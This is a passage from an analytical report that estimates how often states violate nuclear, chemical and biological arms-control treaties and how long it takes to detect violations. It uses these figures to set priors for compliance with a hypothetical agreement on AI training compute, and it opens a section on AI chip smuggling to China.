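Small changes to the list also affect the rates. Taiwan ratified the NPT and ran a secret programme that American pressure ended in 1988, but most countries do not recognise it as a state and it is not among the seven. Including it would raise every rate by a seventh. Replacing the list of programmes with the Board's findings leaves the yearly rate unchanged, because the Board has also made seven findings (two of them against Iran). The two lists share only five states, so the match is a coincidence and does not confirm the rate.

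### What the inspectors missed

Baker's review of verification systems found that safeguards without an additional protocol did badly at finding hidden sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and the IAEA did not notice. It also missed Yugoslavia's research and South Korea's attempted purchases. North Korea was the exception, because when inspectors first measured its nuclear material in 1992, they found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

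On that count, inspectors gave the first warning in one case out of seven, or 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 58%. The true figure is probably lower than 14%, since the seven include only programmes that somebody eventually discovered. With a detection probability this low, the correction formula would put the true number of violators at several times the number inspectors catch, although intelligence services, defectors and exile groups have exposed some of the programmes that inspectors missed.

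Inspectors checked the sites a government had declared, and the safeguards system was never designed to find hidden ones. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared site. Iraq came close in 1990, when it planned to take highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan. States that wanted a bomb generally built undeclared facilities instead. An AI agreement that provided for monitoring only declared clusters would likewise encourage parties to build undeclared ones.

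Baker is more positive about the strongest systems, and rightly concludes that safeguards with an additional protocol have had no known major failure, but these safeguards have hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons under both a basic safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and inspectors detected its undeclared activities. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any detection probability. The protocols are also newer than the basic agreements, and an undiscovered failure would not appear in the record.

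There is some reason to think few such failures exist. Governments that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know, because a secret bomb deters nobody and brings no prestige. New leaders also sometimes expose what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, Baker counts only Israel and South Africa as slow to announce it. The argument is weaker for AI, since a government that trained a secret model might gain more by using it quietly than by announcing it.

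Baker also says that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT. American intelligence agencies judged in the 1990s that North Korea, then still a party, had produced one or possibly two bombs. Nobody has confirmed this, and North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, after it had withdrawn from the treaty. If the agencies were right, North Korea is an exception to Baker's claim.

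### Iran and the date of a violation

Iran has been on and off the Board's agenda since 2003, and its case shows how much a count of violations depends on who judges them. The exile group made its allegations in August 2002, and inspectors visited the sites the following February. By November 2003 the IAEA's director general had listed years of unreported uranium imports, enrichment experiments and plutonium separation. The Board did not call this non-compliance until September 2005. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran in the meantime.

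Several later resolutions criticized Iran without making a formal finding. In 2009 the Board called Iran's failure to report the underground enrichment plant at Fordow "inconsistent with" its obligations, and in 2012 it expressed "serious concern". The Congressional Research Service notes that neither phrase is a formal finding, and that the 2020 and 2022 resolutions about undeclared material contain none. Counting all the critical resolutions would give a much higher number than two.

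The US State Department went further than the Board in 2005, concluding that Iran was trying to make nuclear weapons, in violation of Article II. Two years later, US intelligence agencies judged that Iranian military bodies had worked on weapons until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped. By 2016, the State Department regarded the issues behind its earlier findings as resolved. The Congressional Research Service says only that Iran "may" have violated Article II. Someone counting violations could therefore record Iran's case as a violation of the ban on weapons, a breach of safeguards, or both.

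The violation found on 12 June 2025 is harder to date. The Board cited Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, as quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). But the IAEA (2025) had assessed that the three locations in question, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. An analyst could assign the violation to the early 2000s, when the programme existed, to the period from 2019, when Iran withheld answers, or to 2025, when the Board ruled. In a dataset organised by year, each choice puts the violation in a different row, and entering all three would count it three times.

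Sources disagree about the year of the IAEA Board's finding against Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026, while the IAEA and the Congressional Research Service both date it to June 2025. The Board adopted a resolution in June 2026, but it contained no new finding. Anyone who merged the two accounts without reading the resolutions would count the same violation twice.

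### Iran in late 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the 2025 vote, and the United States followed on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation in July. Inspectors regained access to some undamaged sites, but most of their work stopped again when Israel and the United States launched a second war on 28 February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China, which can each veto any action in the Council, then joined Iran in a statement saying the decision "lacks a legal basis".

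By November the IAEA still could not account for the material. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, writes in a report quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Inspectors cannot verify the state or location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to bomb grade, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran announced the plant on the day of the 2025 finding. Inspectors were due to visit the next morning, but the bombing began then, and a year later the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was.

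An analyst should record Iran's failure to report and give access separately from diversion to a weapon. The Board has established the failure, even though Iran disputes its duty to comply. The public evidence about diversion is thin, and being unable to rule it out is different from having found it. The American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

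Iran's refusal of access is some evidence of diversion, but weaker evidence than it would be in peacetime. Iran says safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible" and accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. A state with nothing to hide might also keep inspectors away if it expected another attack. If 90% of states that had diverted material would refuse access in these circumstances, and 60% of states that had not diverted any would also refuse, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

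But France, Germany, Britain and the United States argue that Iran can arrange inspections when it wants them, in a statement published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Their argument has some merit, because thirteen declared facilities were unaffected by the attacks of June 2025, yet inspectors reached only the power plant at Bushehr in the reporting period that ended in June 2026. A reasonable analyst might therefore raise the ratio to 2 or 3, which would still be far from proof.

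### States without a conclusion

Each year the IAEA publishes what it could conclude about each state under safeguards. Only the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use covers both declared and undeclared activity. The figures for 2025 come from the agency's annual statement, as reported in Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. Iran's line is calculated by subtraction.

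| Safeguards in force | Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | All material in peaceful use | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | Declared material only; evaluation continuing | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement, no additional protocol | Declared material only | 32 |
| Iran | Incomplete even for declared material | 1 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | None | 11 |
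| No comprehensive agreement in force | None | 3 |

Inspectors could therefore give an assurance about undeclared activity for 75 of the 185 non-nuclear-weapon parties (excluding North Korea), or 41%. The IAEA reports the same number of states with the broader conclusion for 2024. Baker reports 60 states with unfinished evaluations for 2021 and 62 for the year before the pandemic, so the backlog is not new.

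Treating the 110 states as suspects would be wrong. The old small quantities protocols, which are for states with little or no nuclear material, suspend the IAEA's right to carry out verification there, so the agency has no basis for a conclusion. Ukraine lacks the broader conclusion because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) attributes this to conditions outside Ukraine's control and adds that inspectors found no sign of a proliferation concern.

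But compliance in these years is not confirmed either. The 0.08% rate includes all 185 states in its denominator, so a year in which nobody could look for a hidden programme counts as much as a year in which inspectors looked hard and found nothing. Counting only the years with a broader conclusion would remove the years nobody could check, but it would also bias the rate, because the IAEA gives that conclusion to states it has already examined and found satisfactory.

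### Treaties between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made a series of agreements limiting their nuclear forces. The table lists three prominent cases in which the US government formally accused Moscow of a breach, but there were others. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States never ratified. Baker notes that the two sides made several accusations under treaties with weaker monitoring.

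| Case | Treaty | Who made the finding | Response from Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar near Krasnoyarsk | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | United States, in the mid-1980s | Denied it, then admitted it in 1989 |
| 9M729 cruise missile | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States in 2014; NATO agreed in 2018 | Denied it and made countercharges |
| Refusal of inspections | New START, 2010 | United States, in January 2023 | Admitted refusing, but denied that this was a breach |

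The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar deep in Siberia, pointing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. Six years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, the only such admission in the three cases, and the government agreed to dismantle it.

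The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of testing one, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres and that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019. In the New START dispute, Russia openly refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

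Baker lists six American–Soviet or American–Russian arms limitation treaties: the three in the table, the SALT I interim agreement, START I and the 2002 Moscow Treaty. The table's three findings give a rate of 50% per treaty. Counting only Washington and Moscow as parties, the six treaties total about 208 party-years, so the rate is 1.4% per party-year, roughly eighteen times the NPT's. Including SALT II and the accusation made under it would raise both rates. Work on the radar and on the missile lasted about a decade each, and the refusal of inspections lasted more than three years. Together these periods cover about 12% of the party-years.

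These rates depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Baker looks for secret and serious violations under the three treaties with extensive inspections (INF, START I and New START), and finds one allegation, about the 9M729 missile. That is one in about 122 party-years, or 0.8%. This excludes Russia's refusal of inspections under New START because it was open, though it deprived the United States of much of what the treaty promised. Baker also notes that neither side is widely thought to have attempted the worst violation, keeping far more strategic weapons than the limits allowed.

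The United States made all the findings in the table. No body like the IAEA's 35-member Board ruled on compliance, so each government judged its rival. An American analyst who uses only American findings therefore gets a record of violations by Moscow and none by Washington. Baker describes Russia's allegations as relatively minor or tenuous, and most Western experts would probably agree, but a Russian or Chinese analyst would start with a different list. The notification agreement's joint secretariat might narrow the difference by giving both sides the same reports, but each government would still draw its own conclusions from them.

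A rival's findings can also be wrong. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts had estimated the size of Soviet explosions with a formula suited to the Nevada test site. The rock beneath the main Soviet site transmitted seismic waves more efficiently, so the formula overestimated explosions there. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, found the measurements consistent with Soviet compliance. Counting this accusation as a violation would have raised the total in the table from three to four.

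### Iraq, missed and then imagined

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981. Iraq then started a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not visit. It revived electromagnetic separation, a method from the 1940s that few experts expected anyone to use again. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors correctly reported that the declared material was in order. Those reports gave almost no evidence about whether a hidden programme existed, because inspectors had hardly any chance of finding one.

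Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors powers that no safeguards agreement had provided. They followed a defector's information, photographed enrichment equipment that soldiers were trying to drive away, and seized documents describing work on a weapon. Many estimates put Iraq within a few years of a bomb. More concealment came to light in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan and the government handed over papers it had withheld. The failure in Iraq led to the additional protocol, and Baker credits it with persuading governments to strengthen safeguards.

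It also changed how analysts thought about Iraq. By 1998 inspectors had destroyed or removed what they knew of the nuclear programme, but when they left that December, American agencies lost their best source. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of those agencies, stated that Iraq had started to rebuild the programme. Much of the evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for enrichment centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the conclusion that Iraq had started to rebuild the programme.

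Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his staff had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

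In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that analysts had reasoned from Iraq's past deception and had in effect required proof that the weapons did not exist. When they saw little evidence of a programme, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding it well. Their starting assumption was understandable, because Iraq had hidden an enrichment programme from inspectors for years. But they should have counted that history only once, in the prior, and they used it again to interpret the tubes and to dismiss the inspections.

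The table shows the effect with invented but plausible numbers, starting from a 70% prior based on Iraq's record. If inspectors would have found a revived programme 70% of the time and never reported one that did not exist, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.3.

| Reading of the evidence | Prior | Ratio for the tubes | Ratio for the inspections | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes point to centrifuges; inspections ignored | 70% | 5 | 1 | 92% |
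| Tubes could be for either use; inspections ignored | 70% | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Tubes could be for either use; inspections counted | 70% | 1 | 0.3 | 41% |
| The same, with a lower prior | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 11% |

Even an analyst who deeply distrusted Saddam Hussein should have been less sure in March 2003 than in October 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons. An analyst who assigns the inspections a likelihood ratio of one is claiming that inspectors could not have found such weapons even if Iraq had them, and should have said so before the inspections began.

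American analysts misjudged other nuclear programmes besides Iraq's. *Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, finds that US intelligence sometimes overestimated a country's nuclear progress and sometimes underestimated it. In September 1949, for example, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, although the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. Errors in both directions make it hard to correct for bias. An analyst who raises every estimate because the Soviet programme was underestimated in 1949, or Iraq's in 1991, will do worse in a case like Iraq in 2003, when the estimate was already too high.

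## Violation rates from chemical and biological weapons agreements

Chemical and biological weapons resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do in their overlap with private industry. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which few private companies handle. A factory that makes pesticides or vaccines uses much of the same equipment as a chemical or biological weapons plant, and private firms own most of that equipment. A dangerous laboratory can also fit inside an ordinary building. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the chemical and biological weapons bans for lessons about AI because AI also has civilian and military uses. A computing cluster large enough for a big training run is harder to hide than a laboratory, but its purpose is just as easy to disguise.

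The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, requires declarations and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In mid-2025 the CWC had 193 parties and the BWC 189, according to Trust & Verify (2025).

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the CWC in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The attack helped push Syria into the treaty but doesn't count as a violation, because Syria was not yet a party. Within a year, inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. President Bashar al-Assad still kept using chemical weapons, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

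OPCW investigators have named the Syrian armed forces as users of chemical weapons in four reports, dated April 2020, April 2021, January 2023 and January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In another report they named the Islamic State group, whose attacks don't belong in a violation rate because an armed group is not a party to the treaty. The OPCW also judged Syria's first declaration inaccurate and incomplete. In April 2021 the treaty's parties adopted a decision on Syria's "possession and use" of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2025) and suspended its voting rights.

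Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors search properly. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others. *US welcomes progress in uncovering Syria's undeclared chemical weapons program* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that laboratories identified two warfare agents in buried barrels. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions. Syria destroyed 42 of them in August and has since regained its rights under the treaty.

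The accusations against Russia come mainly from other governments. Britain says that Russia used Novichok nerve agents in Salisbury in March 2018, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* adds that Russia "highly likely" poisoned Navalny with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. The OPCW confirmed the type of nerve agent in the first two cases but did not say who had used it. Russia denies all three accusations.

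OPCW reports have confirmed the presence in Ukraine of riot control agents such as tear gas, which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The reports cover five instances, according to the United States' *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use (Ukraine)*. Ukraine claims more than 10,000 breaches, a figure the UK government repeats in its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In November 2026 Britain was still calling for the OPCW to identify those responsible, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. An analyst counting incidents could record five violations or 10,000, depending on the source, while counting party-years would give about five at most, all belonging to one state.

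### The OPCW's list and Washington's list

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) certified four parties as non-compliant: Russia, Syria, Iran and Burma. It says Iran never declared the chemical weapons it sent to Libya in the 1980s and is developing incapacitating drugs as weapons, and that Burma never declared an old mustard gas programme. The department also says it cannot certify China's compliance because of military research on toxins and on drugs such as fentanyl. Declining to certify compliance is weaker than finding a violation.

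The United States added Sudan to its list in May 2025 (Bruce, 2025, *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*). In July 2026, American diplomats said that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024 and remained non-compliant in 2025 (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). A Sudanese government committee says it found no evidence of this. Syria may leave the American list as its new government destroys what Assad hid.

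Neither list includes Libya, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government declared mustard-filled shells that he had concealed, and OPCW inspectors verified them in early 2012. The OPCW had no need to accuse a government that had come forward on its own, but Gaddafi's concealment was still a violation.

The table compares the resulting rates. The CWC had accumulated roughly 5,200 party-years by the end of 2026. The last column assumes that Burma, Iran and Russia have been in violation since they joined, that Syria's violation ended when Assad fell, and that Sudan was in violation in 2024 and 2025.

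| What the analyst counts | States | Share of 193 parties | Share of party-years in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW findings only | Syria | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| OPCW findings and Libya's hidden shells | Syria, Libya | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| US findings | Burma, Iran, Russia, Sudan, Syria | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The American list contains more than seven times as many party-years in violation as the OPCW's. Iran and Russia account for much of that gap, with 29 years each if the American findings are correct. Excluding only the finding on Iran would lower the American rate by about a third.

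As with the nuclear treaties, the average violation rate across all parties is a poor guide to the behavior of states that already have the relevant capability. Eight parties have declared chemical weapons stockpiles since the CWC began. Libya and Syria did not declare all of theirs, and the United States says that Russia didn't either. That makes two or three out of eight, or 25% to 38%. The sample is tiny, but this range is probably a better starting point than 0.5% for a state that already has the capability in question.

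### The American compliance reports as data

The State Department's reports are the closest thing to a ready-made list of alleged violations across several treaties. The series goes back to January 1984, and Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, used it in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* to review 35 years of American judgements on Moscow. The reports also grade their conclusions, so an analyst can separate firm accusations from concerns. In its general arms control report, the U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the BWC, but it expressed only concerns about China and Iran. Counting only firm findings gives 2 of 189 parties, or 1.1%, and including the concerns doubles that rate.

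The United States first certified Russia, Syria, Iran and Burma as violators of the CWC between April 2018 and 2019, but some of the conduct it cited dates back to the 1990s. The Salisbury poisoning explains some of this timing, but not why Iran's incomplete declaration from the late 1990s became a formal violation only in November 2018. A change in American policy or standards probably contributed. Counting violations by year of certification would therefore wrongly suggest a surge in cheating around 2018.

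The reports' coverage also changes. The public 2018 report discussed only Russia under the BWC, and the 2019 report added other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). Those countries could have been added even if no country had started a new programme between the two reports.

A more basic objection is that outsiders cannot check many of the findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the department for offering little evidence. Some evidence may be secret for good reasons, but outside analysts still have to decide how much to trust a conclusion without seeing it.

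Other governments would list different violations. Iran (2025) accuses the United States of developing incapacitating drugs itself and refers to a "long list" of American non-compliance, without giving details. One American breach is easy to document, because the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Russia missed the same deadline by five years. Both countries destroyed their declared stocks under inspection, so these delays count as breaches but not as secret cheating.

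### Why inspectors find attacks and miss stockpiles

All four OPCW reports that name Syrian forces concern attacks. An attack leaves casualties, witnesses, contaminated soil and pieces of the munition, often with video taken within minutes, but a hidden stockpile produces almost no evidence until somebody moves, uses or talks about it. In both Libya and Syria, inspectors saw the hidden weapons only after the old government fell.

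Between April 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections and visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. These routine inspections are cooperative and were designed to check what a state has declared, so even thousands of successful visits reveal very little about undeclared sites.

Violations involving chlorine are even harder to detect, because a state may lawfully own this industrial chemical for treating water, and there may be nothing to find until it is used in an attack. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* points out that Syria could still attack people with chlorine after giving up its declared nerve and mustard agents.

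The CWC allows any party to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at hidden sites (OPCW, *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*). The accused state cannot refuse, though three quarters of the Executive Council can vote to block the inspection (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). No party has ever requested one, even against Syria, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the procedure "uncharted territory".

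The United States has formally accused five parties without asking to inspect any of them, so a lack of inspection requests does not mean that nobody has had serious suspicions. Officials say they prefer to try diplomacy first. Other reasons are also plausible. A government may know that a programme exists without knowing which building to search, a request may reveal an intelligence source, and an inspection that found nothing would help the accused.

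The OPCW's record contains no results from the one procedure designed to find concealed weapons. Its low violation rate reflects how often investigators can attribute an attack to a state, and it gives almost no information about how many states keep weapons they never use. A secret training run resembles an unused stockpile more than an attack, so the OPCW's 0.2% would be a particularly bad prior for the notification agreement.

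### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and became a party in 1975. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text, along with the United States and Britain. It already had a biological weapons programme and expanded it after signing. In 1973 and 1974 the leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines but developed weapons for the military. Biopreparat and the army's own institutes came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

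The first serious clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present that explanation. Several respected American scientists found it plausible, which was reasonable because anthrax does spread through meat and no outsider had examined the site.

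In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. The accusation was correct, but the administration had little public proof and its sources did not reveal the programme's size. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a far larger effort than Western intelligence had suspected, including work to develop antibiotic-resistant plague. Wasil and colleagues write that the programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it. That is fair about its scale but leaves out the 1984 accusation.

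Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private about the Soviet biological weapons programme, partly because they did not want to weaken him. A British and American team toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their Soviet hosts still denied making weapons. The two governments considered their evidence very strong, but anyone relying on public sources at the time would have missed it. Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme in April 1992, 17 years after the Soviet Union became a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, moved to the United States later that year and supplied much of the detail. The U.S. State Department says Russia absorbed the programme and never dismantled it, but Russia denies having a biological weapons programme.

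### The view from 1985

By the end of 1985, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had about 100 parties, with roughly 900 party-years of membership between them. No party had admitted a violation and no international body had found one, so an analyst counting only confirmed cases would have estimated a violation rate of zero.

The Soviet Union had been running the largest biological weapons programme in history for that entire period. South Africa, also a party, had started a secret chemical and biological programme in 1981, which witnesses described to its Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. Together the two states were in violation for about 15 party-years, so the true rate was at least 1.7%. If American officials are right that China's programme lasted until at least the late 1980s, China was a third violator from the time it joined in 1984.

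Even a violation rate of 1.7% is too low for judging a capable state, because most parties could not have built such weapons. Until 1984 only three of the treaty's parties were acknowledged nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), and one of the three was violating it. One in three is a crude estimate, but it would have given an American official a better prior for whether Moscow was complying than 900 party-years of apparent compliance.

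The analyst's arithmetic would have been correct, but it would have been a mistake to treat the absence of confirmed violations as evidence of compliance, because the treaty gave nobody the power to look for violations.

### Yellow rain

Counting every accusation as a violation would instead have overstated the violation rate. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons called trichothecenes in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people ill, and an American laboratory reported finding the poisons in leaf samples.

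Later tests did not support the US claim that yellow rain was a toxin weapon. British laboratories found no trichothecenes in the samples they examined, and US Army chemists failed to confirm most of the early results. A United Nations team could neither prove nor rule out the attacks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen that honeybees had eaten and excreted, and they watched wild bees in Thailand release showers of these droppings. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and some researchers still think that the refugees suffered chemical attacks of some kind. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots much better than they explain all the reported illnesses. A dataset of violations should therefore record yellow rain as a disputed accusation and give the toxin claim a low probability of being true.

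The January 1984 report made both accusations against the Soviet Union, about the secret programme and about the toxins. Rejecting the whole report because bees could explain the toxin evidence would have meant rejecting the correct finding along with the doubtful one. A reader who accepted all of it would have counted three violators among about a hundred parties: the Soviet Union, Laos and Vietnam. That rate is close to what historians now believe about 1985, but two of the three names were probably wrong, and South Africa was missing. A plausible total therefore does little to help an analyst judge one particular state.

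### How long discovery takes

The table gives the delay between the start of a violation and the first formal finding. For comparison, it includes Iran's secret enrichment work, which led to an IAEA finding.

| Case | Violation began | First suspicion | Formal finding or confirmation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological programme | 1975 | By 1980 | US finding, 1984; admission, 1992 | 9 years (17 to the admission) |
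| Iran's undeclared enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | IAEA Board, 2005 | 20 years |
| Libya's hidden chemical shells | 2004 | 2011 | No finding; inspectors verified them in 2012 | 8 years |
| Syria's hidden chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 | CWC parties, 2021; munitions found, 2026 | 7½ years (12½ to the munitions) |
| Syria's chlorine attacks | 2014 | 2014 | Joint UN–OPCW inquiry, 2016 | 2 years |
| Syria's attack on Douma | April 2018 | April 2018 | OPCW, January 2023 | Nearly 5 years |
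| Nerve agent in Salisbury | March 2018 | March 2018 | US finding, April 2018 | 1 month |
| Sudan's alleged attacks | 2024 | January 2025 | US finding, April 2025 | About 1 year |

Investigators or governments attributed every attack in the table within five years. Findings on the four concealed programmes took between 7½ and 20 years, about 11 on average. If the notification agreement were three years old, none of the four would have led to a finding yet.

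A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose that a violation could have begun at any time since an agreement entered into force T years ago, and that the delay before a finding follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m years. The chance that a finding has already come is

d = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m)

Suppose monitors detect violations at a constant rate, taking 11 years on average, and a violation is equally likely to have begun at any time since the agreement took effect. The chance that they have detected it is then about 12% after three years, 34% after ten and 54% after twenty. If monitors also never accuse a compliant party, three years without a finding lower a 10% probability of violation only to about 9%.

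The model probably underestimates how long monitors take to detect a violation. It uses an exponential distribution, which allows for some quick discoveries, but none of the four concealed programmes was found quickly. The average delay also excludes any programme that is still secret, and including those would make it longer. Chip inventories and better satellites might shorten the delay for AI, but no government has tested them against a state trying to hide a training run.

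The same delays in detecting violations distort the older treaties' records for recent years. A state that began hiding nerve agent in 2020 would probably not appear on any list of known violators yet. Finding few violations dated after 2020 therefore would not mean that compliance has improved.

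## Violation rates from export controls and AI company commitments

The records of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties show how states treated their promises. Two newer records are closer to AI. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rule on a large scale. AI companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, and researchers have scored how well they kept them. Neither record contains a state breaking an agreement, so an analyst has to be careful when using them to predict whether states would comply with one.

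### How many chips smugglers moved to China

Nobody observes the total number of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that came to light. An early attempt is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up cloud providers as fronts, buy in bulk and send part of each order to China. The paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, though estimates of the share range from 1% to 40%.

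In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates how much of it was diverted to China over the whole period to the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI based these figures on estimates of how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many turned up for sale in China.

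The first estimate starts from public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two companies account for roughly nine tenths of that: buyers allegedly diverted 141,000 in servers made by Supermicro, an American manufacturer, and 111,000 seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also discounts all the allegations by about a fifth, because some may be false or exaggerated. With the midpoints of those ranges, the calculation is roughly:

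(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

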